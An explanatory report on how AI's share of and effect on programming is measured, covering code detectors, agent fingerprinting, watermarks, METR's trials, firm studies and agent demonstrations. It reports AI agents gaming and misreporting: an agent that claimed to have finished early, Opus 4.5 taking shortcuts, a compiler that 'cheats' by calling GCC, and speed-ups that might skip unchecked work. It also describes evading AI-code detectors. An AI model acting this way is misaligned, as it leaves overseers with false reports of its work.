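| Human | 76.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| AI | 2.8% | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Mixed | 2.2% | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% |
| Disguised AI | 7.3% | 18.6% | 1.9% | 72.2% |

The detector found AI involvement in nearly all the mixed code, but labelled more than half of it as wholly AI-written. An authorship share based on these labels would credit the model with much human-written code. This problem would be common, since a third of the agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues logged ended in code written by both a person and an AI. The detector also labelled almost a quarter of the purely human code as involving some AI.

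The detector did fairly well on disguised code because its training set included examples of it. Droid reports how detectors perform without such examples in training. Orel, Paul and colleagues produced disguised code by telling models to write like a human and by training other models on 157,000 pairs of human and AI answers to prefer the human style.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught only 10 percent of the disguised samples, and GPTSniffer caught 49 percent. A detector called M4 caught 73 percent, but mostly because it labelled too much code as AI-written. It recognised only 40 percent of human code as human. The team's own detectors, which were trained on disguised code, caught 92 percent, and the larger of them recognised 98 percent of human code.

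Detectors can therefore learn to recognize AI-written code disguised by methods they were trained on. But the training and test samples came from the same two methods, and someone who wants to hide AI use can try a different one. They can also run a public detector on their code and keep revising it until it passes.

### Telling agents apart

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports a much higher score on a different problem, identifying which of five known agents submitted a pull request. Using 33,580 pull requests from these agents, Ghaleb trained a classifier on 41 features of the commit messages, the pull request and the code. It reached an F1 score of 97.2 percent.

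That score is an average weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, and Codex submitted 65 percent of them. The classifier identified Codex and Copilot almost perfectly, but it identified only 57 percent of Claude Code's pull requests and often misclassified them as Devin's. If each agent counts equally, the average F1 is about 89 percent.

Most of the useful information came from how agents describe their work. The most important feature was the proportion of multi-line commit messages, with 45 percent of the total weight. Features of the code itself mattered less overall, but they helped identify Claude Code, which wrote many conditional statements and comments. A co-author trailer also adds a line to a commit message, so part of the classifier's success may come from signatures that simpler searches already find.

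Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use the method to find agents' work submitted under a person's name. His data can't show whether that would work, because they contain no human pull requests. The classifier can only choose among five agents, so it would label even a change written entirely by a person as the work of one of them. Telling agents from people would require human examples in the training data and a measured false-alarm rate, and Ghaleb leaves tests on pull requests submitted by people to future work. Developers who let an agent write the code but write the commit messages themselves would also remove the strongest clue.

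### Watermarks

A model's provider could avoid guesswork by building a detectable pattern into the code as the model writes it. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the best-known scheme, which Ji and colleagues describe, a secret rule uses the preceding tokens to divide the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list. The model then chooses green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and check whether there are more than expected by chance.

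The scheme depends on the model having more than one plausible next token. After `for order`, the next token in Python is almost certain to be `in`, and a slight preference for green tokens won't change that. Editing weakens the watermark further, because a changed token may no longer be green and also alters the green lists for the tokens after it.

The watermark's signal fades quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance, the watermark raises this to 70 percent wherever the model has a free choice, and the code is 200 tokens long.

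| Code | Expected green tokens | Chance of at least that many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice at every token | 140 | About 1 in 100 million |
| Syntax dictates half the tokens | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| The same, after a person rewrites half | 110 | About 1 in 11 |

At odds of 1 in 350, a collection of 31 million human functions of this length would contain nearly 90,000 that pass the same test by luck. Longer files give a stronger signal, so a watermark would work best on large amounts of unedited code.

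Watermarking also works only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Someone running a downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Wang and colleagues point out that watermarking also can't identify the large amount of existing AI code that was generated without it.

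## Measuring what the model adds to a developer's work

Researchers can estimate whether a developer would have finished the same work without a model, and how much longer it would have taken, by comparing similar work done with and without AI. They don't need to know who wrote any particular line. Even a perfect watermark wouldn't provide these estimates, because it would identify only the text that the model produced.

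### Why chance should decide which tasks get AI

The simplest method is to compare the tasks developers chose to do with AI to the ones they did by hand, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer has ten easy tasks that take one hour each and ten hard ones that take four, and AI doesn't change how long any of them takes. If she uses AI on eight of the easy tasks and two of the hard ones, her tasks with AI take an average of 1.6 hours and the rest take 3.4. AI seems to have cut her time by more than half. A similar error could explain the link Daniotti and colleagues found between AI use and 2.4 percent more commits.

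In a randomised trial, the developer lists her tasks, and a coin toss then decides whether she may use AI on each one. With enough tasks, the easy and hard ones divide about evenly between the two groups, so a large difference in average time is probably due to AI.

Listing the tasks first also settles what counts as output. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can raise the number of lines of code or pull requests without raising productivity. A model may write longer code that does the same job, and developers may split the same work into more pull requests. If the task is to fix a particular bug, extra lines don't count as extra output.

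Early trials found large gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises one by Peng and colleagues, in which AI raised productivity by 56 percent for developers writing a web server in JavaScript. It also describes three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks with AI. Becker and colleagues object that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of code in the model's training data.

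### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran their own trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new code. The tasks were mostly bug fixes and new features that took about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

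When the coin toss allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. When it didn't, they had to work without any generative AI, including code completion. The trial therefore measured the effect of being free to use AI, which is the choice developers normally have. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

The measured effect is a ratio of average times:

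effect = (time with AI allowed ÷ time without AI) − 1

Before each coin toss, developers forecast how long the task would take under both conditions. Becker and colleagues used these forecasts to adjust for differences in difficulty. They also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
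| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured in the trial | 19% longer |

The measured slowdown was 19 percent, but its confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent, so its size was uncertain. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five of them contributed. They warn that many of these are specific to the setting and that later models might well speed up the same developers. The developers knew their code extremely well, and only 44 percent had used Cursor before. The 19 percent figure is out of date as a measure of how much AI helps programmers now.

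The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured has held up better. If a task took 119 minutes with AI, a developer who thought AI had saved 20 percent of the time must have believed it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, whereas the trial's results imply about 100.

The developers in the trial reported their own completion times as well as the mistaken estimates. They could record how long a task took, but they had to guess how long it would have taken under the other condition. Every survey that asks programmers how much AI helps them depends on the same kind of guess. The trial's result can't be used to correct such surveys in general, since people may judge a large gain more accurately than a small loss.

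### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. For the new developers, it estimates that AI shortened tasks by 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. Because both intervals include zero, AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

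METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, especially those who expected the most from AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

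Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50 percent. If she withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving falls to 10 percent. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which it says limits the bias. But the missing tasks are the ones with the greatest expected savings, so the bias could still be large.

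Participants were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is, which would again hide part of the gain. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some also wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, so the finished work was not quite comparable.

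METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder too. It concludes that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. That estimate had moved from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster, though the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

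Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more reason to refuse to take part, since they might have to do all their work without AI. Such a trial would also need more participants to detect the same effect. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which researchers choose the tasks.

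The result can also depend on when researchers stop measuring. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, most of the early advantage disappeared. A trial that ended after the first task would have missed this loss. The loss would probably be smaller for someone who still had the agent, so the later test measures dependence on the tool as well as lasting benefit.

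### From more code to more finished software

When a developer works faster, the company doesn't necessarily finish more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies through about 300 million records of code changes, tasks and meetings. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, and ran from January 2021 to March 2026.

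Chen and Stratton compared changes in output at companies that had adopted AI with changes at companies that hadn't yet. If adopters' output rose from 100 to 140 while other companies' output rose from 100 to 125, they would attribute 15 of the 40 points to AI. This assumes that output would have changed by similar amounts in both groups without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is reasonable because legal checks, security approval and small pilots delay some companies much longer than others. But a company may also adopt agents because it is about to start a large project, a possibility that choosing adopters at random would rule out.

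In the August 2026 version, Chen and Stratton found that coding agents raised lines added by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. They measured finished work by the number of issues resolved in Jira, a program companies use to assign and track tasks. That number didn't rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent. They also found no sign that the issues had become larger, which could have hidden a rise in output.

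The paper's 14 November revision includes data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | No significant increase | +13.7%, borderline |

The new estimate for issues is above the August version's limit of 12 percent. Both could be right for their own periods, since the added months include newer agents and more practice using them. The earlier finding that companies finish no more software with agents therefore looks less certain, but finished work still seems to grow much more slowly than code.

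Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review, which people still mostly do. In the November version, they report that the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1 percent and comments per change rose by 38.6 percent. They estimate that work on writing code fell by 22.7 percent while work on reviewing it rose by 43.4 percent. Their model predicts that output will grow by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as much as coding.

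The review figures are good evidence that agents give reviewers more to do, but they don't establish that slow review explains the whole gap between code written and work finished. If an agent uses 130 lines where a person would have used 100, the line count rises by 30 percent even though the software does no more. Pull request counts are less affected by wordy code, but developers can still split the same work into more pull requests.

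*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found a similar pattern. Completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. IT Brew reports that interactive agents increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Two companies could therefore accurately report gains of 741 percent and 20 percent from the same tool if one counted lines of code and the other counted releases.

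Even if developers merge more work, they may not be getting more done per hour. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report on more than 500 developers who merged 27.2 percent more pull requests but also made 19.6 percent more commits outside their normal hours. Some of the extra merged work may have come from longer working hours.

LeadDev reports on a University of Chicago study in which companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39 percent more pull requests, with no significant rise in changes that developers soon had to undo. The estimate comes from comparing 24 organisations that used the agent with only eight that didn't, so unusual growth at one or two of the eight could noticeably change the result.

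Without a comparison group, researchers can blame agents for changes that were happening anyway. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 open-source developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but the same happened among 228 developers in projects with no visible agent activity. Awan concludes that the changes reflect wider trends. But many agents leave no trace, so some of those 228 developers may have been using AI too, which would make its effect look smaller.

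The only large change Awan links to agents is a 76.8 percent increase in the length of pull request descriptions. She counts this as better documentation by developers. But a model may have written many of the longer descriptions, in which case the increase is a poor measure of the developers' effort.

### Anthropic's staff poll

Anthropic's evidence about its own staff concerns much newer models, but it has no comparison group. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams. According to Anthropic, it asked them how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

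Anthropic expects the real gain was "somewhat lower" but gives no figure. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact meaning of the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps. It still considers the overall claim plausible.

The METR trial gives a rough idea of how much such an error could matter. The developers in 2025 thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold estimate by the same factor would still leave a large gain, of about 2.7 times. Nobody knows whether the factor applies to different people using a much stronger model.

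By the arithmetic used earlier for Google, a fourfold gain for a whole job also requires that the parts AI doesn't speed up previously took no more than a quarter of the person's time. A researcher who used to spend two days of a five-day week in meetings, reading results and deciding what to try next could become at most two and a half times as productive unless AI shortened those activities too.

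Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one strict reading of the claimed uplift, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but each worked four times as fast. The poll doesn't establish this, because respondents reported on their own output. If everyone writes code four times as fast and then waits for the same reviewers, the company's output rises by less than the median answer suggests. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

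The poll is useful evidence that most respondents felt AI helped them greatly. It also avoids some of the inflation in the company's eightfold figure for merged code, because its question was about output on work people would have done anyway. It can't replace a measurement of how long that work takes without AI, and presumably very few of the respondents had worked without AI recently.

### Claude as the judge

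Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code completes what its staff ask for. Another Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if Claude Code clearly did the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

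A Claude judge may score another Claude's work too highly, or may count a confident report at the end of a session as proof that the code works. Anthropic doesn't say how often the judge agrees with a person who has checked the result. If the judge was equally lenient throughout, its leniency would raise the level more than the trend, and a rise from 26 to 76 percent is hard to explain by leniency alone.

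Changes in how people work could explain some of the change in the success rate. An engineer who has come to trust the agent may read its output less closely and correct it less often, leaving fewer corrections for the judge to detect. The tasks may have changed too, which Anthropic warns can cause short-term fluctuations. The success rate describes how much the agent can do with its users' help. It doesn't show how much time the agent saved them, because there is no record of the same tasks done without it.

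Anthropic separately tested whether its models could choose a better next step than its researchers. It collected 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Given the work up to that point, various models proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, with access to the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

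Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20 percent.

The first set of moments favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made mistakes. If you picked out a chess player's blunders and asked a weaker player for a move in each position, the weaker player would often do better, because most other moves improve on a blunder, but would still lose a normal game. Hindsight adds to the models' advantage because the judge had information about the detour that followed the researcher's direction, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion and discovered its problems.

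If a model won 64 percent of the time when the researcher was about to go wrong and 20 percent when the researcher was about to do well, its overall win rate would depend heavily on how often each situation occurs.

| Share of moments when the researcher goes wrong | Model's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 51% |

The model would come out ahead overall only if researchers went wrong in more than about two thirds of cases. Real sessions also contain many ordinary moments that belong in neither set, so the true win rate could differ from all of these rates. Researchers don't know in advance when they are about to make a mistake, and someone who always followed the model's advice would avoid some detours but abandon many good ideas.

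Anthropic says the 129 moments don't allow a fair comparison between models and people. It uses the researchers' choices as a fixed standard for comparing one model with the next, and how the moments were selected matters much less for that purpose. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of the 129 comparisons than Opus 4.5 did, which is a meaningful improvement. Its size is uncertain because there are so few moments, and both scores depend on the same kind of judge.

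### Work that nobody would have done by hand

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who supervised Claude estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is a little under one fix per working day, a believable pace for someone repairing unfamiliar code.

But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Fixing the errors by hand would have taken an engineer four years, and the company had not chosen to spend that time. If it could have assigned an engineer to the errors and decided against it, the repairs were probably worth less to it than four years of that engineer's time. They may still have been worth much more than Claude's work cost.

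In such cases there is no single correct figure for uplift. For example, an engineer might need ten weeks to finish a project by hand but only five with AI. Since no other important work is waiting, she spends the next five weeks on repairs that would have taken 50 weeks by hand, though her employer would have been willing to spend only five weeks of an engineer's time on them.

| What is counted over the ten weeks | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
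|---|---|---|---|
| The original project only | 1 project in 10 weeks | 1 project in 5 weeks | 2 times |
| All work, at the time it would take by hand | 10 weeks' worth | 60 weeks' worth | 6 times |
| All work, at its value to the employer | 10 weeks' worth | 15 weeks' worth | 1.5 times |

The first figure measures what METR's trials measure, since they use tasks developers had already planned to do. It leaves out the repairs entirely. The second includes them but values them at a price nobody would have paid. The third is closest to what the employer gained, but it requires knowing what the repairs were worth, and companies rarely estimate that before deciding to leave a problem alone.

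Measuring what a model adds gets harder as models improve, because developers change what they attempt. Some developers told METR that they now choose tasks that suit an agent. A trial limited to tasks they would have chosen without an agent misses whatever they gain from this change. However, an estimate based on everything they now produce includes work they previously judged not worth doing.

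## Tests and demonstrations in which the model works alone

When a person and a model finish a task together, the success may reflect a skilled person or a strong model. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by fixing a task in advance and having the model do it alone. Any difference between two models' results on the same task must then come from the models, the software around them, or luck.

A test in which the model works alone can't predict how well it would do with a person, since a model that does badly by itself may still be very useful to someone who notices its mistakes.

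"Alone" usually means that nobody steps in while the model is running, but people still do a lot before the run starts. In SWE-bench, a standard coding test that Anthropic describes, a model gets a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. People have already found the bug, described it and written the tests. In two years, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect. This is strong evidence that models can repair bugs that somebody has described, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a routine that gives correct results too slowly, as Skarupke's colleagues did.

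The scoring method can help the model too. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results over 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in roughly a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents could see after each attempt whether they were getting closer. Researchers working on open problems often can't do that. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

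People decide what to report after the run. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 can complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, by a METR measure that requires success only half the time. If each attempt had an even chance of success, someone who ran such a task four times would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success to show. A video of that success would look the same as a video of a model that never fails. Benchmarks limit this selection by fixing the tasks beforehand and counting failures.

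In Cognition's first demonstration of its Devin agent, in March 2024, a video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a software developer, compared the video with the job posting and objected that the client had asked for something else. He also pointed out that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself.

### How much the harness matters

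A model's score also depends on its harness. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug in 60 percent of attempts. One harness gives it a single attempt, while another allows up to three and runs reliable tests after each. If the attempts are independent, the model succeeds 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, of the time in the second harness. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model that has misunderstood a bug tends to misunderstand it again. Even so, a company could make its model look much better than a rival's by testing the two in different harnesses.

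Cursor's attempts to have agents build a web browser show the effect of the harness in a real project. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a series of harnesses that he and his colleagues at Cursor tried.

| Harness | What happened |
|---|---|
| One agent, prompted repeatedly to keep going | It lost track of the work and often declared success too early |
| Equal agents sharing one coordination file | Twenty agents got through as much work as one to three |
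| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | Coordination improved, but everything waited for the slowest worker |
| A lead agent that also planned, with workers | It stopped starting new agents and claimed to have finished |
| Planners that hand parts of the job to further planners and workers | The system ran for a week, with a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour |

This wasn't a controlled experiment. Cursor switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's models after the early single-agent attempts, so the first row differs from the rest in model as well as harness. The later versions appear to have used closely related OpenAI models, though, and they still ranged from nearly stalling to working continuously for a week.

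Small details of a harness can matter. Cursor's agents had to lock the shared file before claiming a task, and they often held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Carlini also used locks for the 16 agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler, but he gave each task its own text file, and Git forced an agent to choose another task if the first was already claimed. His agents coordinated well enough to finish. He also used a newer model, so the file layout may not explain the whole difference. Still, his agents divided up the work without a leader, so the problems in Cursor's first attempt didn't show that agents are unable to do so.

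A harness can also suit one model better than another. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* quotes Cursor's finding that Opus 4.5 "tends to stop earlier and take shortcuts when convenient." Stopping early is a serious fault in a harness that waits for one agent to finish. It matters much less in Carlini's harness, which starts a new session whenever the last one ends. Cursor also concluded that "the harness and models matter, but the prompts matter more", and people wrote the initial prompts.

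### Anthropic's speed-up task

Comparisons between models are more reliable when the task stays the same. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

| Who improved the code | Average speed-up | Time for a job that originally took 100 minutes |
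|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 times | 33 minutes |
| A skilled researcher, in four to eight hours | About 4 times | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 52 times | 2 minutes |

The code from Mythos Preview runs about 13 times as fast as what a skilled researcher would have after four to eight hours. Anthropic calls this "superhuman", which seems fair for this kind of task. But the researcher's fourfold speedup is only a reference point, and the researcher might get much further in a week. Anthropic also doesn't say how long Claude took or how much computing power it used, so the numbers are better evidence of the final code's quality than of how quickly Claude works.

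Anthropic warns against treating the multiple as a real-world gain in training speed, because its size depends on how much the starting code can be improved. If nine tenths of a program's running time is waste, anyone who finds and removes it can make the program ten times as fast. An equally skilled programmer might gain only a few percent on a program that engineers have already tuned for months.

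The rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is a very large improvement, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 17 times as good, because speed-ups multiply. Three successive threefold improvements make a program 27 times as fast, and four make it 81 times as fast, so a speed-up of 52 is equivalent to between three and four of the threefold gains that Opus 4 achieved.

The result also depends on the correctness checks that people wrote. A program can become faster by skipping necessary work, and if the checks don't cover that work, the change will count as a genuine speed-up.

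### The C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's agents wrote theirs in two weeks without internet access. They used the programming language Rust, and the compiler depends only on Rust's standard library. It can compile the Linux kernel for three processor families, along with large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

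Carlini didn't write the compiler's code, but he describes doing a lot of other work. He set the requirements and parts of the design, including an internal representation of programs that makes them easier to optimise. Most of his effort went into the environment around the agents. He found good test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, he built automatic checks to prevent this. Nobody directed the individual sessions, but Carlini kept changing the tests and checks as the agents worked.

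Carlini also relied on GCC, a free compiler that people have developed since the 1980s. The agents made good progress on test suites with hundreds of separate tests, but got stuck on the Linux kernel because all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the harness could switch more of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

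This method needs an existing, correct compiler. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence that agents could rebuild a well-understood program when they had extensive tests and a working reference. A team writing the first compiler for a new language would have neither, and might get much worse results.

GCC also does some of the finished compiler's work. On x86 processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. Claude's version of that code came to more than 60 kilobytes, but Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for this part. Carlini says Claude "simply cheats here." On the other two processor families, Claude's compiler can compile the kernel without GCC. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, the programs that complete the translation.

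InfoQ qualified the claim of autonomy in its headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, was generally impressed and sees AI coding as automating implementation, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important. That fits Carlini's account, in which he specified what he wanted and the agents worked out how to build it.

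Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because Claude couldn't go online. The term usually means that the programmers have never read the code they are imitating. GCC's source code is public, and Claude's training data very probably included it, along with textbooks and many smaller compilers. Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned before the run. This doesn't make the compiler a copy, and Claude still had to produce 100,000 lines of Rust that worked together.

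Carlini disclosed most of the weaknesses himself, including that the compiler produces slower programs with every optimisation switched on than GCC does with none. He tried hard to fix several faults, but often broke something else. He published the source code, so critics could check his claims. He has given the same task to the whole Claude 4 series, and says Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but not one that could compile large projects. He doesn't say whether the tests and harness stayed the same, so some of the progress since then may come from improvements to them.

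### Cursor's browser

Cursor's browser caused a much bigger argument, partly because the company's first claims were stronger than its evidence. In January 2026, its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that agents running without interruption for a week had built a browser that "kind of works". The post had more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). In a discussion on the forum Hacker News that began with a comment by pavlov, another user quotes Truell as describing over 3 million lines of code and a "from-scratch" rendering engine, but Cursor's blog post gave the size as over 1 million lines.

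The code was public, so programmers tried to run it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that compiling the code produced 34 errors and that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had also not identified any version that would reproduce its screenshots. embedding-shapes proposed that, at minimum, the browser should compile and display a trivial web page.

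Wilson Lin (wilsonzlin), the engineer behind the project, replied on Hacker News that the harness sometimes leaves the code incomplete, as it had when Cursor published the post. He said he had added a newer version that fixed the build. He later explained that requiring every commit to be correct had slowed the agents badly, so Cursor let them leave small errors for others to fix.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes following the new build instructions and getting a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign next to one of them. The critics were right that outsiders couldn't run the published version, but the agents had produced software that could display real pages.

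The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" was harder to defend. The Hacker News user nindalf found that the project depended on code for reading HTML and CSS from Servo, an existing browser engine. Others found Taffy, a library that arranges parts of a page, and QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. Some commenters dismissed the browser as a wrapper around Servo. Lin objected that the agents were building most of the main components themselves, including other parts of the layout system and a JavaScript engine. But Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, also acknowledged that the JavaScript work included a copy of a parser from one of his earlier projects.

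*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) summarises an interview in which Lin gave more detail. The agents had chosen nearly all the libraries, and Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves. One agent added QuickJS to avoid waiting for the agents working on the new engine. Another had switched JavaScript off, so none ran in Lin's demonstration. The repository therefore contained code for a "custom JS VM", but users of the browser couldn't benefit from it yet.

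Cursor also gave the agents the official web standards in the repository, and in earlier stages the agents compared screenshots of their browser with correct images. A browser suits this kind of experiment because people have already specified in great detail how it should behave.

It seems that nobody guided the agents during the week-long run. Lin says the harness gave him no way to steer them, only to stop them. But the whole project took about three weeks, and his team changed the instructions between runs. Early instructions led agents to spend time on obscure features. The first simple version of the browser had a design that couldn't be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. A later run came with a list of forbidden libraries. A person who reads the results of each run and rewrites the instructions for the next is still steering the project, though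 less often than someone who watches every step.

The public record didn't show who had repaired the build. Users asked Lin whether an agent had fixed the errors by itself, whether he had told it to, or whether a person had done it. One user found that Cursor's agent was involved in a commit that fixed errors. Another noticed that more than 3,700 commits carried the username "root" but only two carried "Ubuntu", the usual name when someone logs in to an Amazon cloud server by hand. This hints that a person was involved in those two commits, but it is very weak evidence because Git takes the name from the machine's settings.

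Experts also disagreed about the browser's quality. One Hacker News commenter with browser development experience said that the rendering loop ignored web standards and the design "could never support anything resembling a real-world web engine." Willison was impressed by how well the browser displayed pages. Both judgements can be right, because a program can work on simple cases and still be impossible to extend.

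*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes the most useful response, a rival attempt by the critic embedding-shapes, who spent three days directing a single Codex agent as it wrote a browser in 20,000 lines of Rust. The browser used no outside Rust libraries and relied on the operating system for images and text. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The two may differ in what they can display, and a person guided the smaller one throughout. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to measure Cursor's achievement by the number of lines or agents. Lin's stated goal was to study how agents work together, and for that purpose a week of mostly productive work is a more relevant result than the browser.

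### The product with no hand-written code

Outsiders could inspect the compiler and the browser. OpenAI's million-line product is an internal beta with some outside testers, so nearly everything known about its code comes from OpenAI. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* identifies the product as a data analysis agent.

Lopopolo reports that three engineers, later seven, worked with Codex for five months and merged about 1,500 pull requests. Codex created the initial structure, guided by a small set of existing templates. The engineers divided the application into fixed layers and had Codex write automatic checks to reject code that breaks the rules. They also gave Codex ways to operate the application through a browser and read its logs and performance data. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product.

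"No manually-written code" describes the team's repository, which relies on public libraries that people wrote. Codex sometimes wrote its own version of a small library, because the team found that easier than working around code the agent couldn't inspect properly. The million lines also include documentation and internal tools, so the product itself is smaller than that.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. By that estimate, the same team would have needed just over four years by hand. Nobody built a version by hand for comparison, and a human team would probably have written fewer lines and fewer internal tools. The METR trial showed how far developers can misjudge even tasks of a couple of hours, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor.

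The accounts also differ on human code review. ZenML describes a rule of no review, while Lopopolo describes review as optional. The difference affects how much of the quality control to credit to Codex.

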